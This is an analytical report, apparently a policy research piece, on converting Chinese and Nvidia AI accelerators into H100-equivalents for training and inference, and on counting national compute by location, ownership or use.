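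This greatly affects the result. 杨 reports a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens per day. Across 50,000 devices, that is about 230 tokens, or 67 trillion operations, per device per second.

| If the 50,000 devices were | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 910Bs | 320 | 21% |
| 910C dies (25,000 chips) | 400 | 17% |
| Complete 910Cs | 800 | 8% |

The first two are close to the 18% from Pangu Ultra MoE and about half of what Meta and DeepSeek achieved by the same shortcut. The third would be remarkably poor, and it conflicts with Meituan's description of the memory.

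Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar overall speed with different assumptions. They assume an MFU of 30%, taken from Huawei's result, and that the cluster made progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Their central estimate for the run is 33 days, close to the 35 days it would take at a trillion tokens a day. But Meituan's figure describes steady operation, so the low speed probably came more from low utilization than from breakdowns. Training of an earlier Meituan model, on accelerators of an unnamed make, had 98.48% availability, according to besthub.dev's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model*.

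Meituan's other efficiency claims are harder to use. 杨 reports that the company raised its MFU by a factor of 1.5 and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, but gives no starting value for either. eesel AI quotes a throughput gain of over 35% compared with a "naive implementation", which is too vague to serve as a baseline.

### DeepSeek's Huawei chips

When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Ascends. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's chips for some of the training. "Training" could mean the initial run over trillions of tokens or later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that use much less compute. Huawei didn't specify which in its statement.

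In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For training, they estimate a ratio of eight to ten to one against the GB300, which would make the same allocation equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. They conclude that the chips could handle much of DeepSeek's later-stage training, but find no evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial run.

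Nobody outside these companies has published a measurement of a large training run on Ascends. Huawei wants to sell chips, Meituan wants to promote its model, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's model relies on Huawei's MFU figure. Customers' choices are more independent evidence. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers had trained over 90% of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, and that Huawei had sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help adapt their code. Much of that preference may reflect how few Ascends existed at the time. But DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs, which is hard to explain if Ascends perform as well in training as a weight based on peak performance implies.

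### Why many weak chips are worth less than their sum

An inventory treats three chips with a weight of 0.33 as equal to one H100. That is about right for separate small jobs. In a single training run, the three weaker chips do less than one H100 because the work is divided more finely and there are more chips that can fail.

Pangu Ultra's published settings show the first effect. Huawei divided the model into eight consecutive stages on different chips, an arrangement known as pipeline parallelism. The later stages have nothing to do until the first data reaches them, and the early stages run out of work before the last ones finish. With p stages and n pieces of data passing through them, the idle share of the time is:

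idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

Huawei processed 2,048 text sequences per parameter update. It ran 128 copies of the model in parallel, so each copy got 16 sequences. With eight stages, the idle share would be 7 ÷ (16 + 7), or 30%. Huawei reduced this to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller slices of the model instead of one large one, so the first data reached every chip sooner.

If Huawei doubled the cluster to 16,384 chips, each of the 256 copies would get only eight sequences, and the idle share would rise to 47%, or to 13% with the thin slices. Doubling the chips would therefore multiply the output by only 1.5, or by 1.9 with the thin slices. Processing more sequences between updates would keep the chips busier, but beyond a certain batch size each extra sequence contributes less to the model's learning.

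A cluster of H100s reaches the same limit at a higher total peak speed, because it needs fewer chips for the same arithmetic. American labs also lose efficiency when they build very large clusters. The penalty for weak chips is the additional efficiency they lose compared with an H100 cluster of equal total peak speed.

Failures also reduce the time spent training. If one chip stops, the others usually have to wait, and the run restarts from the last saved copy. Zhao and colleagues point out that the chance of a failure somewhere rises in proportion to the size of the system. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If each interruption took 15 minutes, Meta would have lost 8% of its time, which fits its statement that more than 90% was productive.

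Matching that cluster's peak arithmetic with 910Bs, at 0.34 H100e each, would take about 48,000 chips. If each 910B failed as often as an H100, the run would stop every 63 minutes, and 15-minute interruptions would take up 24% of the time. The Huawei cluster would then do 17% less work than the H100 cluster, even with the same MFU between interruptions. This difference would be smaller with faster recovery and larger if 910Bs failed more often than H100s.

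Chips from different makers combine even less well. Huawei's, Cambricon's and Alibaba's processors use different software, networks and number formats, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several of them. The smaller makers' chips can still be useful for training, because the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model, and a lab can do many of the experiments on separate small clusters.

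### CloudMatrix and Atlas

Part of the loss comes from slower links between servers. In the Pangu Ultra cluster, each chip had fast links to the seven others in its server but a link of only 25 gigabytes per second to chips in other servers, half of what DeepSeek had. Huawei's large systems extend fast links across more chips. CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips through optical links so they can work as one machine.

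DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips. That many would fit inside one CloudMatrix, so tokens could travel between them without crossing a slow network. Engineers could also divide up the model more freely. If the fast links let them use four pipeline stages instead of eight, with 16 sequences per copy, the idle share in the simple formula would fall from 30% to 16%. Meituan says its superpod layout increased training throughput by about 30%, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

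A CloudMatrix has a peak of 307 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, at 800 trillion per chip. One of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks has about 180 quadrillion. Huawei gets 1.7 times the arithmetic by using more than five times as many chips, so its system has more parts that can fail. Blablová and Rahman say that CloudMatrix's links have less than half of NVLink's bandwidth and that the main AI programming tools don't support Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

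Huawei is planning much larger systems. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports optically linked Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips with up to 120 quintillion operations per second. That would be 7.7 quadrillion per chip, almost four times the Ascend 950's 4-bit rating, so the figure must refer to a later chip or a more generous way of counting operations. Either way, it is a peak rate. A cluster of this size would keep most of a training run's communication on fast links, but an analyst has no reason to raise the training weight until someone reports the performance such a cluster achieves.

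### Training weights for the 910C

The table starts from the 910C's peak weight of 0.77 and assumes that H100s have an MFU of 40% and are productive 90% of the time. The 910C's MFU of 30% comes from Pangu Ultra MoE, assuming the 910C does as well as the 910B. The last three rows use the range of productive time that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider, with 60% near the middle. The final column multiplies each weight by the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count.

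| Case | 910C's MFU | Productive time | Training weight | Total for 650,000 chips (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal MFU | 40% | 90% | 0.77 | 500,000 |
| Lower MFU | 30% | 90% | 0.58 | 375,000 |
| Lower MFU, some extra downtime | 30% | 75% | 0.48 | 313,000 |
| Lower MFU, more downtime | 30% | 60% | 0.39 | 250,000 |
| Lower MFU, severe downtime | 30% | 40% | 0.26 | 167,000 |

The fourth row, for example, is 0.77 × (30 ÷ 40) × (60 ÷ 90). An MFU of 20% with no extra downtime would give the same weight, and that may be more realistic, judging by Meituan's throughput.

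Throughput provides a check on the weights that doesn't depend on reported MFU. The 910Bs that trained Pangu Ultra MoE did about half the work that their peak weight predicts, and the same shortfall would put the 910C at about 0.4. If Meituan's devices were 910C dies, each complete chip delivered 133 trillion operations per second, or 0.39 of what Meta got from an H100. If they were complete 910Cs, the weight would be 0.20.

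Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten 910Cs per GB300 implies a weight of 0.25 to 0.32 for the 910C, since a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100e. Because only the GB300 can train in FP8, its usable peak speed is already about six times the 910C's, before any difference in utilization.

Lowering the 910C's weight from 0.77 to 0.39 removes about 250,000 H100e, or 9%, from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. Halving the 910B's weight as well removes another 100,000. These weights are relative to the H100, but much of the newer US capacity is in Blackwells, which may not reach 40% utilization either. If a B200 reached only 30%, like the 910C, its training weight would fall from 2.27 to 1.70. It would still be worth about three 910Cs, as it is at peak, before accounting for any difference in downtime.

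## Adjusting the weights for inference

An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by peak arithmetic, but as about 1.2 H100s when it generates text for only a few users at a time. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of that work, and the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. An inference weight is therefore of little use unless the analyst specifies the workload.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate how fast a chip can run a model by comparing the time it needs for its calculations with the time it needs to fetch the data. A chip does both at once, so only the slower one matters. This is the roofline model, and *Technology solutions targeting the performance of gen-AI inference in resource constrained platforms* (2026) uses it in this form:

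step time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

A single H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits, or one byte per parameter, can read a 4,000-token prompt in one step, meaning one pass through the model. The chip has to perform about 560 trillion operations, which takes 283 milliseconds at its peak 8-bit speed. It has to fetch the 70 gigabytes of parameters only once, which takes 21 milliseconds. Arithmetic takes 13 times as long, so it sets the speed of prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. An H20 would need 1.9 seconds for the same prompt, so its weight for prefill is again 0.15.

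Memory bandwidth, rather than compute, limits decode for one user, because each new token needs only two operations per byte read. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H20 can perform 74.

*KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out that memory can limit an operation on one chip while arithmetic limits it on another, because the balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput differs between chips. The H20 and the H100 are an extreme case.

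### The H20's two weights

When an operator batches *n* requests together, the chip still reads 70 gigabytes per step but performs *n* times as many operations. Arithmetic becomes the limit when *n* exceeds the peak speed divided by twice the bandwidth:

H20: 296 trillion ÷ (2 × 4.0 trillion) = 37 requests

H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion) = 295 requests

Model size cancels out, so these limits apply to any model that uses all its parameters for every token. The table shows the resulting times for the 70-billion-parameter model.

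| Simultaneous requests | H20 step (ms) | H100 step (ms) | H20's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 30.3 | 20.9 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 60.5 | 20.9 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 121 | 20.9 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 242 | 36.2 | 0.15 |

When a chip serves up to 37 requests at once, the H20's weight is the ratio of its memory bandwidth to the H100's. The two chips are equal at about 44 requests, and above 295 the weight is the ratio of their peak computing speeds. SemiAnalysis' finding that the H20 ran language models over 20% faster than the H100 is consistent with the top of the table, but it would not hold for a chip serving hundreds of short requests at once.

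Two common techniques change these limits. One is the mixture-of-experts design used in models such as DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes only one request in 32. About 1,200 requests would have to share the experts before arithmetic limited an H20 in those layers, so the H20 is better for DeepSeek's models than the table suggests.

Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. With three guesses, the main model processes four tokens per request, so the H20's limit for an ordinary model falls from 37 requests to about nine.

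### Stored context

The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). This cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cached data the chip has to read per request.

The KV cache also takes up memory. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, argues that fair comparisons must include memory capacity because it determines how many chips a model needs. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the standard H20 has 96.

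Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 164 kilobytes of cache per token at 8 bits, or 1.3 gigabytes for a request with 8,000 tokens of context. The next table shows the roofline results for each system when its memory holds as many requests as will fit. The results include the operations for attention and assume that the chips share the work perfectly and need no memory for anything else.

| System | Context per request | Requests that fit (H20 / H100) | Tokens per second (H20 / H100) | H20's weight |
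|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 8,000 tokens | 19 / 7 | 800 / 300 | 2.7 |
| Eight-chip server | 8,000 tokens | 532 / 434 | 14,700 / 18,200 | 0.81 |
| Eight-chip server | 32,000 tokens | 133 / 108 | 5,550 / 4,550 | 1.2 |

When a single chip holds all of the model's parameters, the H100 has 10 gigabytes of memory left and the H20 has 26, so the H20 can serve almost three times as many users. In an eight-chip server, the chips share one copy of the parameters, so the H20's extra memory matters much less.

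In the middle row, the H20's weight stays at 0.81 even though each server has well over 295 requests, which should bring it down to 0.15. This is because the H100s have to read hundreds of gigabytes of stored context at every step and can't use most of their arithmetic capacity. The weight of 0.15 for large batches therefore holds only when the contexts are short.

Model designers can shrink the cache. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, compared with 328 kilobytes for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. With a smaller cache, a chip can hold more users' caches in memory at once, and arithmetic speed again matters more relative to memory, which favors the H100.

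### Combining prefill and decode

Most requests need both stages, so the weight depends on the total time they take. An H20 takes 6.7 times as long as an H100 for prefill and 0.84 times as long for small-batch decode. If an H100 spends half its time on each stage, the H20 takes 3.8 times as long overall, so its weight is 0.27. Averaging the weights for the two stages, 0.15 and 1.19, would give 0.67, which is far too high.

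Prefill's share of inference time has probably been falling. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agentic work now dominates production inference. An AI agent carries out a long task in many turns, each adding a little to the same long context, so the operator can keep the KV cache and process only the new tokens. In the paper's agentic coding benchmark, the cache already holds over 95% of the input. If prefill took only a tenth of the H100's time, the H20's weight would rise to 0.70.

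Operators can also run prefill and decode on different chips. An H20 that only decodes small batches keeps its weight of 1.19 if its owner has other chips for prefill and links fast enough to move the caches between chips. Huawei built the same division into the Ascend 950. Epoch AI lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes per second and the 950PR with 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes per second, and it lists the same processor for both.

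### The 60% figure for the 910C

Calculated weights assume that software lets each chip reach its limits, so measurements are valuable. The best-known measurement for a Huawei chip is that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, though the origin of that figure is unclear.

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes the 60% figure to DeepSeek researchers. According to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference*, Tom's Hardware and Wccftech took it from the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt. Qi, writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, also traces it to an article on AGI Hunt's WeChat account and gives it as "up to" 60%.

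Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes the same number from X user Jin, who based it on "developers experience" and said hand-written code did better. According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports behind the figure are no longer online.

Without knowing the model, batch size and response speed, an analyst cannot tell which workload the 60% figure describes. The figure is at least plausible. The 910C's weight is 0.77 by peak arithmetic and about 0.96 by bandwidth, using the widely reported 3.2 terabytes per second. A result of 0.60 would mean that the 910C achieved a smaller share of its hardware's peak performance than the H100 did, as one would expect given Huawei's less mature software. An analyst who accepts the figure should replace the 0.77 with it rather than multiply the two.

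The figure dates from early 2025, and inference software can change quickly. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) describes an AMD MI355X that served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The whole gain came from three updates to an open-source program running on the same hardware.

### DeepSeek's 950DT and B200 results

Much better evidence appeared in December 2026. DeepSeek published performance charts for its model on Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B200, and TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("5.7 times apart in hardware, only 2.7 times apart in tests") gives values read off those charts.

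The B200 is rated at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 5.6 times the 950DT's 804 trillion. At 4 bits the ratio is 5.8. The B200 also has twice the memory bandwidth. The 804 trillion figure is a fifth lower than Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT, and using it would reduce the chip's peak weight from 0.51 to 0.41.

In prefill, the 950DT processed about 30,000 to 32,000 tokens per second and the B200 about 80,000 to 88,000. The 950DT therefore had 37% of the B200's throughput, although it has only 18% of the arithmetic capacity. TMTPost infers that the B200 wasn't using all of its arithmetic capacity, partly because DeepSeek chose settings that kept communication low and responses fast.

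Both decode tests used the same model, a context of about 130,000 tokens, 64 chips sharing the experts, and speculative decoding with three guesses. The table also lists the speed per user, which is the chip's output divided by the number of requests.

| Requests per chip | 950DT: tokens/s (per user) | B200: tokens/s (per user) | 950DT output as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 (338) | 2,900 (363) | 93% |
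| 16 | 4,700 (294) | 5,600 (350) | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 (213) | 10,500 (328) | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 (131) | 17,900 (280) | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 (71) | 23,800 (186) | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 (39) | 27,600 (108) | 36% |

The 93% is higher than either hardware ratio, since the 950DT has half of the B200's bandwidth. With so few requests, something that affects both chips equally, such as delays in passing data between chips, probably limited their speed. TMTPost attributes the result to software that reduces the data each chip has to read. It also considers eight requests far too expensive for a commercial service. It estimates from DeepSeek's reported average output of 138 tokens per second that the service runs at around 64 requests per chip, where the ratio is 47%.

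Even the 47% overstates the 950DT's relative performance, because the rows compare the chips at the same number of requests but not at the same speed. At 64 requests, a B200 user gets an answer more than twice as fast. If the B200 ran at the 950DT's speed of 131 tokens per second per user, it could serve about 200 users and produce about 25,800 tokens per second in total, based on linear interpolation between the last two rows. The 950DT produces 8,400, about a third as many. Matching the speeds at 16 or 32 requests per 950DT also gives about a third.

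At equal speed, a B200 does the work of about three 950DTs across most of the tested range. If a B200 is worth 2.3 to 2.4 H100s in inference, as its arithmetic and bandwidth both suggest, the 950DT's weight is about 0.75. This is well above its peak weight but well below the 1.19 implied by its bandwidth. Other owners may get less performance from the chip, because DeepSeek is a Huawei customer with unusually good engineers.

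### Claims by MiniMax and Iluvatar

Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax claims its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300.

That comparison changes both the model and the chip, so we couldn't derive a conversion weight from it even if the batch sizes and speeds were identical. A model that reads half as much data per token would alone make up for the 950DT's lower bandwidth. MiniMax could run the same model on a GB300 and would presumably get more from that chip. M4's efficiency counts as effective compute only in the wider sense.

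M4 also moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives, which are much slower than HBM but hold far more data. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius on a server with eight B300s. Adding shared drives for the cache raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7, because the server no longer had to process the same context repeatedly. Chinese operators short of HBM have the most to gain from the technique, but Nvidia's customers can use it too.

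Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller Chinese chip designers, has published benchmarks in which its next-generation Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 at selected inference tasks, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). The company chose the tests, so they probably show the chip at its best. They also don't measure the older Iluvatar chips that China already has.

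### Weighting by memory bandwidth

A simple alternative to H100e is to add up memory bandwidth. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type and finds a worldwide total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, equal to the bandwidth of 20 to 22 million H100s. The total grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, much faster than peak arithmetic.

The measure suits small-batch decode and long contexts, but it ignores arithmetic throughput, so it would count an H20 as 1.19 H100s even for prefill. Some of its inputs are also uncertain. Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch AI has to estimate how many of each it shipped. Epoch AI's memory figures for Huawei's 910B and 910C come from public reporting instead of data sheets.

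HBM bandwidth doesn't work as a measure for chips that don't use HBM. *The Case for More Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's LPU, which keeps its data in memory built into the processor. The LPU's HBM bandwidth is zero, but it can move 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes a more complete measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. The index models agentic workloads and expresses capacity in GB300-equivalents, where one GB300 is a single Blackwell Ultra chip in a 72-chip rack.

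The index distinguishes concurrency (the number of requests per chip), output speed (tokens per second for each request) and throughput (tokens per second for each chip). An operator can usually raise throughput by adding requests, but each user then waits longer. On the industry benchmark MLPerf, one of Nvidia's new Rubin systems produced 804 tokens per second with five requests and 48,929 with 1,536, according to Nexithon Technologies. The speed per user fell from 161 tokens per second to 32. If a comparison doesn't fix the output speed, the measured throughput of the same hardware can vary by a factor of about 60.

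By Epoch AI's estimate, a GB300 has about 25 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. It also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, which uses the same silicon. Those ratios imply scores for two types of chip that smugglers have brought or could bring to China:

| Chip | Score (GB300-equivalents) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
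| H100 | 0.04 | 1 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 0.53 | 13 |
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 1.00 | 25 |

Memory capacity can explain much of the factor of 25, which seems implausible for a chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth. Suppose a model's parameters take up 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which leaves 5 per chip for stored context. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes, which leaves 270 per chip, or 54 times as much. Eight H20s would leave 21 gigabytes per chip, over four times as much as the H100s. Spreading the model over more H100 servers would narrow the gap, but it would also send more data over slower links.

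The factor therefore depends on the workload. For a small model that fits easily on one H100 and answers short questions, a GB300 would be worth much closer to 2.5 H100s. The index also models performance instead of timing real servers, so a good score for a Huawei chip would still need a check like DeepSeek's. Software can make a chip run far slower than its modeled speed.

The choice of measure also affects the growth rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combines the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent (H100e) became 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference because newer chips have more memory and better links per unit of compute.

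### Why racks gain too

Linking many chips together helps most with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's test model had 384 routed experts, which the model chooses among for each token. Dividing them among 64 chips instead of eight cuts the number on each chip from 48 to six. With enough requests, each chip has to read all of its experts at every step. If the number of requests per chip stays the same, eight times as many tokens share each read on 64 chips. DeepSeek tested both setups and got higher throughput with 64 chips at every batch size.

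Spreading a model across more chips increases the traffic between them, which Nvidia's racks can keep on NVLink and separate eight-chip servers can't. SemiAnalysis measured B200s running DeepSeek's R1 model at 941 tokens per second per chip in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, according to Wing VC. Weighting by peak arithmetic would count a chip in the rack as only 10% more than one in the server.

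NVIDIA reports an even larger gain over the older H200, with its GB300 racks serving up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a vendor's best case at one required response speed. The gap per chip would be larger still, because a GB300 has about twice the rated power of an H200.

Huawei's CloudMatrix should benefit for the same reason, since it links 384 chips and has about 49,000 gigabytes of memory. China's H20s and the chips in smuggled eight-chip servers are linked this way only within each server.

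### Weights by workload

The weights below are relative to one H100. The prefill column uses peak 8-bit arithmetic, and the small-batch column uses memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Prefill | Small-batch decode | Other inference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 0.61 | |
| H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.15 for large batches with short contexts; 0.8–2.7 in the stored-context examples |
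| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | |
| Ascend 910B | 0.34 | about 0.5 | |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | about 0.96 | 0.60 (reported, workload unknown) |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 | |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.41–0.51 | 1.19 | about 0.75 (DeepSeek's test at equal speed) |
| B200 in eight-chip servers | 2.27 | 2.39 | |
| GB300 in 72-chip racks | 2.53 | 2.39 | about 25 (Epoch AI's agentic workloads) |

The H20 gains the most from moving from prefill to small-batch decode. If the American chips are H100s, this makes China much closer to the United States in inference than in training, as analysts sometimes conclude. By peak arithmetic, one GB300 equals 17 H20s. On the agentic workloads where a GB300 is worth 25 H100s, it would equal 21 H20s if each H20 counted as 1.2 H100s, or nine if the H20's extra memory raised its weight to 2.7. Giving the H20 its inference weight of 1.2 while leaving the GB300 at its peak-arithmetic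 weight of 2.53 would make the ratio about two to one.

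## Deciding which country a chip counts for

After weighting a chip, an analyst still has to decide which country it counts for. For example, the American company Oracle supplies computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, from a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Outsiders don't know the data center's exact size, so suppose Oracle owns 100,000 B200s there, equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, and rents them all to ByteDance. Those chips could count for Malaysia, the United States or China.

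A country's compute can mean the chips located inside its borders, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies can use, including rented ones. The table applies these three definitions to the Johor chips and to some variations on that case.

| Chips | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips in Malaysia, rented to ByteDance | Malaysia | United States | China |
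| The same chips, rented to an American lab | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| H200s that ByteDance bought but has to keep abroad | Host country | China | China |
| An American company's chips in Virginia, rented to a Chinese lab | United States | United States | China |
| Smuggled chips in a Chinese company's data center in Beijing | China | China | China |

Counting chips by who uses them is best for estimating which models Chinese labs could train next year. Location matters more in a crisis, because a government can seize or switch off only the chips it can reach. An analyst has to use the same boundary for both countries.

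### Chips located in the country

One way to measure how much computing capacity each country hosts is to find individual clusters and add up their performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this and found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%.

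The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, which it estimates cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. It lists 1,401 quintillion operations per second for the United States and 359 quintillion for China. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these equal about 1.4 million and 360,000 H100e, a ratio of 3.9 to 1.

With so little coverage, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity depends heavily on whether American and Chinese clusters are equally easy to find. If the dataset included 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be about 2 to 1. If the percentages were reversed, it would be about 8 to 1.

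The Federal Reserve warns that its Chinese figures are lower bounds. Between December 2024 and July 2025, its American total rose by 52% and its Chinese total by 3%, or about 10,000 H100e. But China bought about 400,000 H20s, worth about 60,000 H100e, between February and April 2025 alone. Missing Chinese data could therefore explain much of the apparent rise in the ratio of American to Chinese capacity from 2.6 to 3.9.

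Customs records cover far more of the market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) describes import data that combine these records with estimates of domestic production. The 72% American and 10% Chinese shares of compute sold since 2022 come from these data. By this method, Oracle's chips in Johor would count for Malaysia.

A customs record shows where a shipment arrived, but the chips may have moved on. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. As with the Malaysian trade figures, China records the servers' origin while Taiwan records their destination, so an analyst who uses only Taiwan's records will count some of China's servers as Malaysia's. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. If so, its 72% could include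 some chips that have left the country.

The choice of customs category also matters. The Federal Reserve tracks three categories that cover AI hardware along with other computer equipment. In July 2025, the imports from Taiwan recorded by the United States in one category were 2.3 times the matching exports recorded by Taiwan, but the two countries' totals across all three categories agreed to within 3%. An estimate based on a single category could therefore be badly wrong even when the overall records are sound.

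### Chips owned by the country's firms

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips. It then assigns the chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centers. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, together owned over 70%. Google had about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it from chips it designs itself.

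That 70% would include Oracle's chips in Johor but excludes those of other American owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, so dividing 70 by 5 would understate the American lead in ownership.

The Chinese figure is also incomplete. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but omits smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers. It may also omit chips that Chinese companies buy through foreign subsidiaries. If the world total is 20 million H100e, China's 5% share is about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from the smaller designers would raise that share to between 9% and 10%. This is close to China's 10% share in the import data, so most of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the missing chips rather than the choice of boundary.

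The United States probably has a larger share of the world's compute when chips are counted by owner rather than by location. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American cloud companies own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 80%, compared with the 72% located in the United States. The two estimates use different methods and dates, but American companies do own a lot of capacity abroad.

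Ownership is a poor guide to which companies have computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Renting hardly affects the American total because the owners and renters are both American. It affects the Chinese total much more because Chinese companies rent a large amount of computing power from foreign owners.

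### Chips the country's firms can use

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to 1.03 million H100e outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation draws a size for each known or suspected project and adds up the sizes. ByteDance's Johor cluster with Oracle is the most important input. The others include Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, as well as data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia. ChinaTalk based its ranges for these other projects on tender documents and news reports. A few inputs are more certain, such as the Chinese company INF Tech's facility, which has a confirmed chip count.

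The simulation then multiplies the sum to allow for undiscovered projects, much as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate uses a detection rate. If the known projects came to 800,000 H100e and were 80% of the real total, the multiplier would be 1.25 and the estimate 1 million H100e. If they were half of the total, the multiplier would be 2 and the estimate 1.6 million. The multiplier is largely a judgment, because there is no survey of cloud customers to calculate it from.

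ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk knows even less about the many smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. The US government may not know either, since in August 2026 one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

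*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The low figure is based on reported deals and, according to the analysis, is more likely if those reports are accurate. The high figure is roughly the American cloud companies' compute minus what American labs rent. Public data don't rule it out, but it isn't plausible, because Chinese companies would have to rent all of the remaining capacity without anyone noticing.

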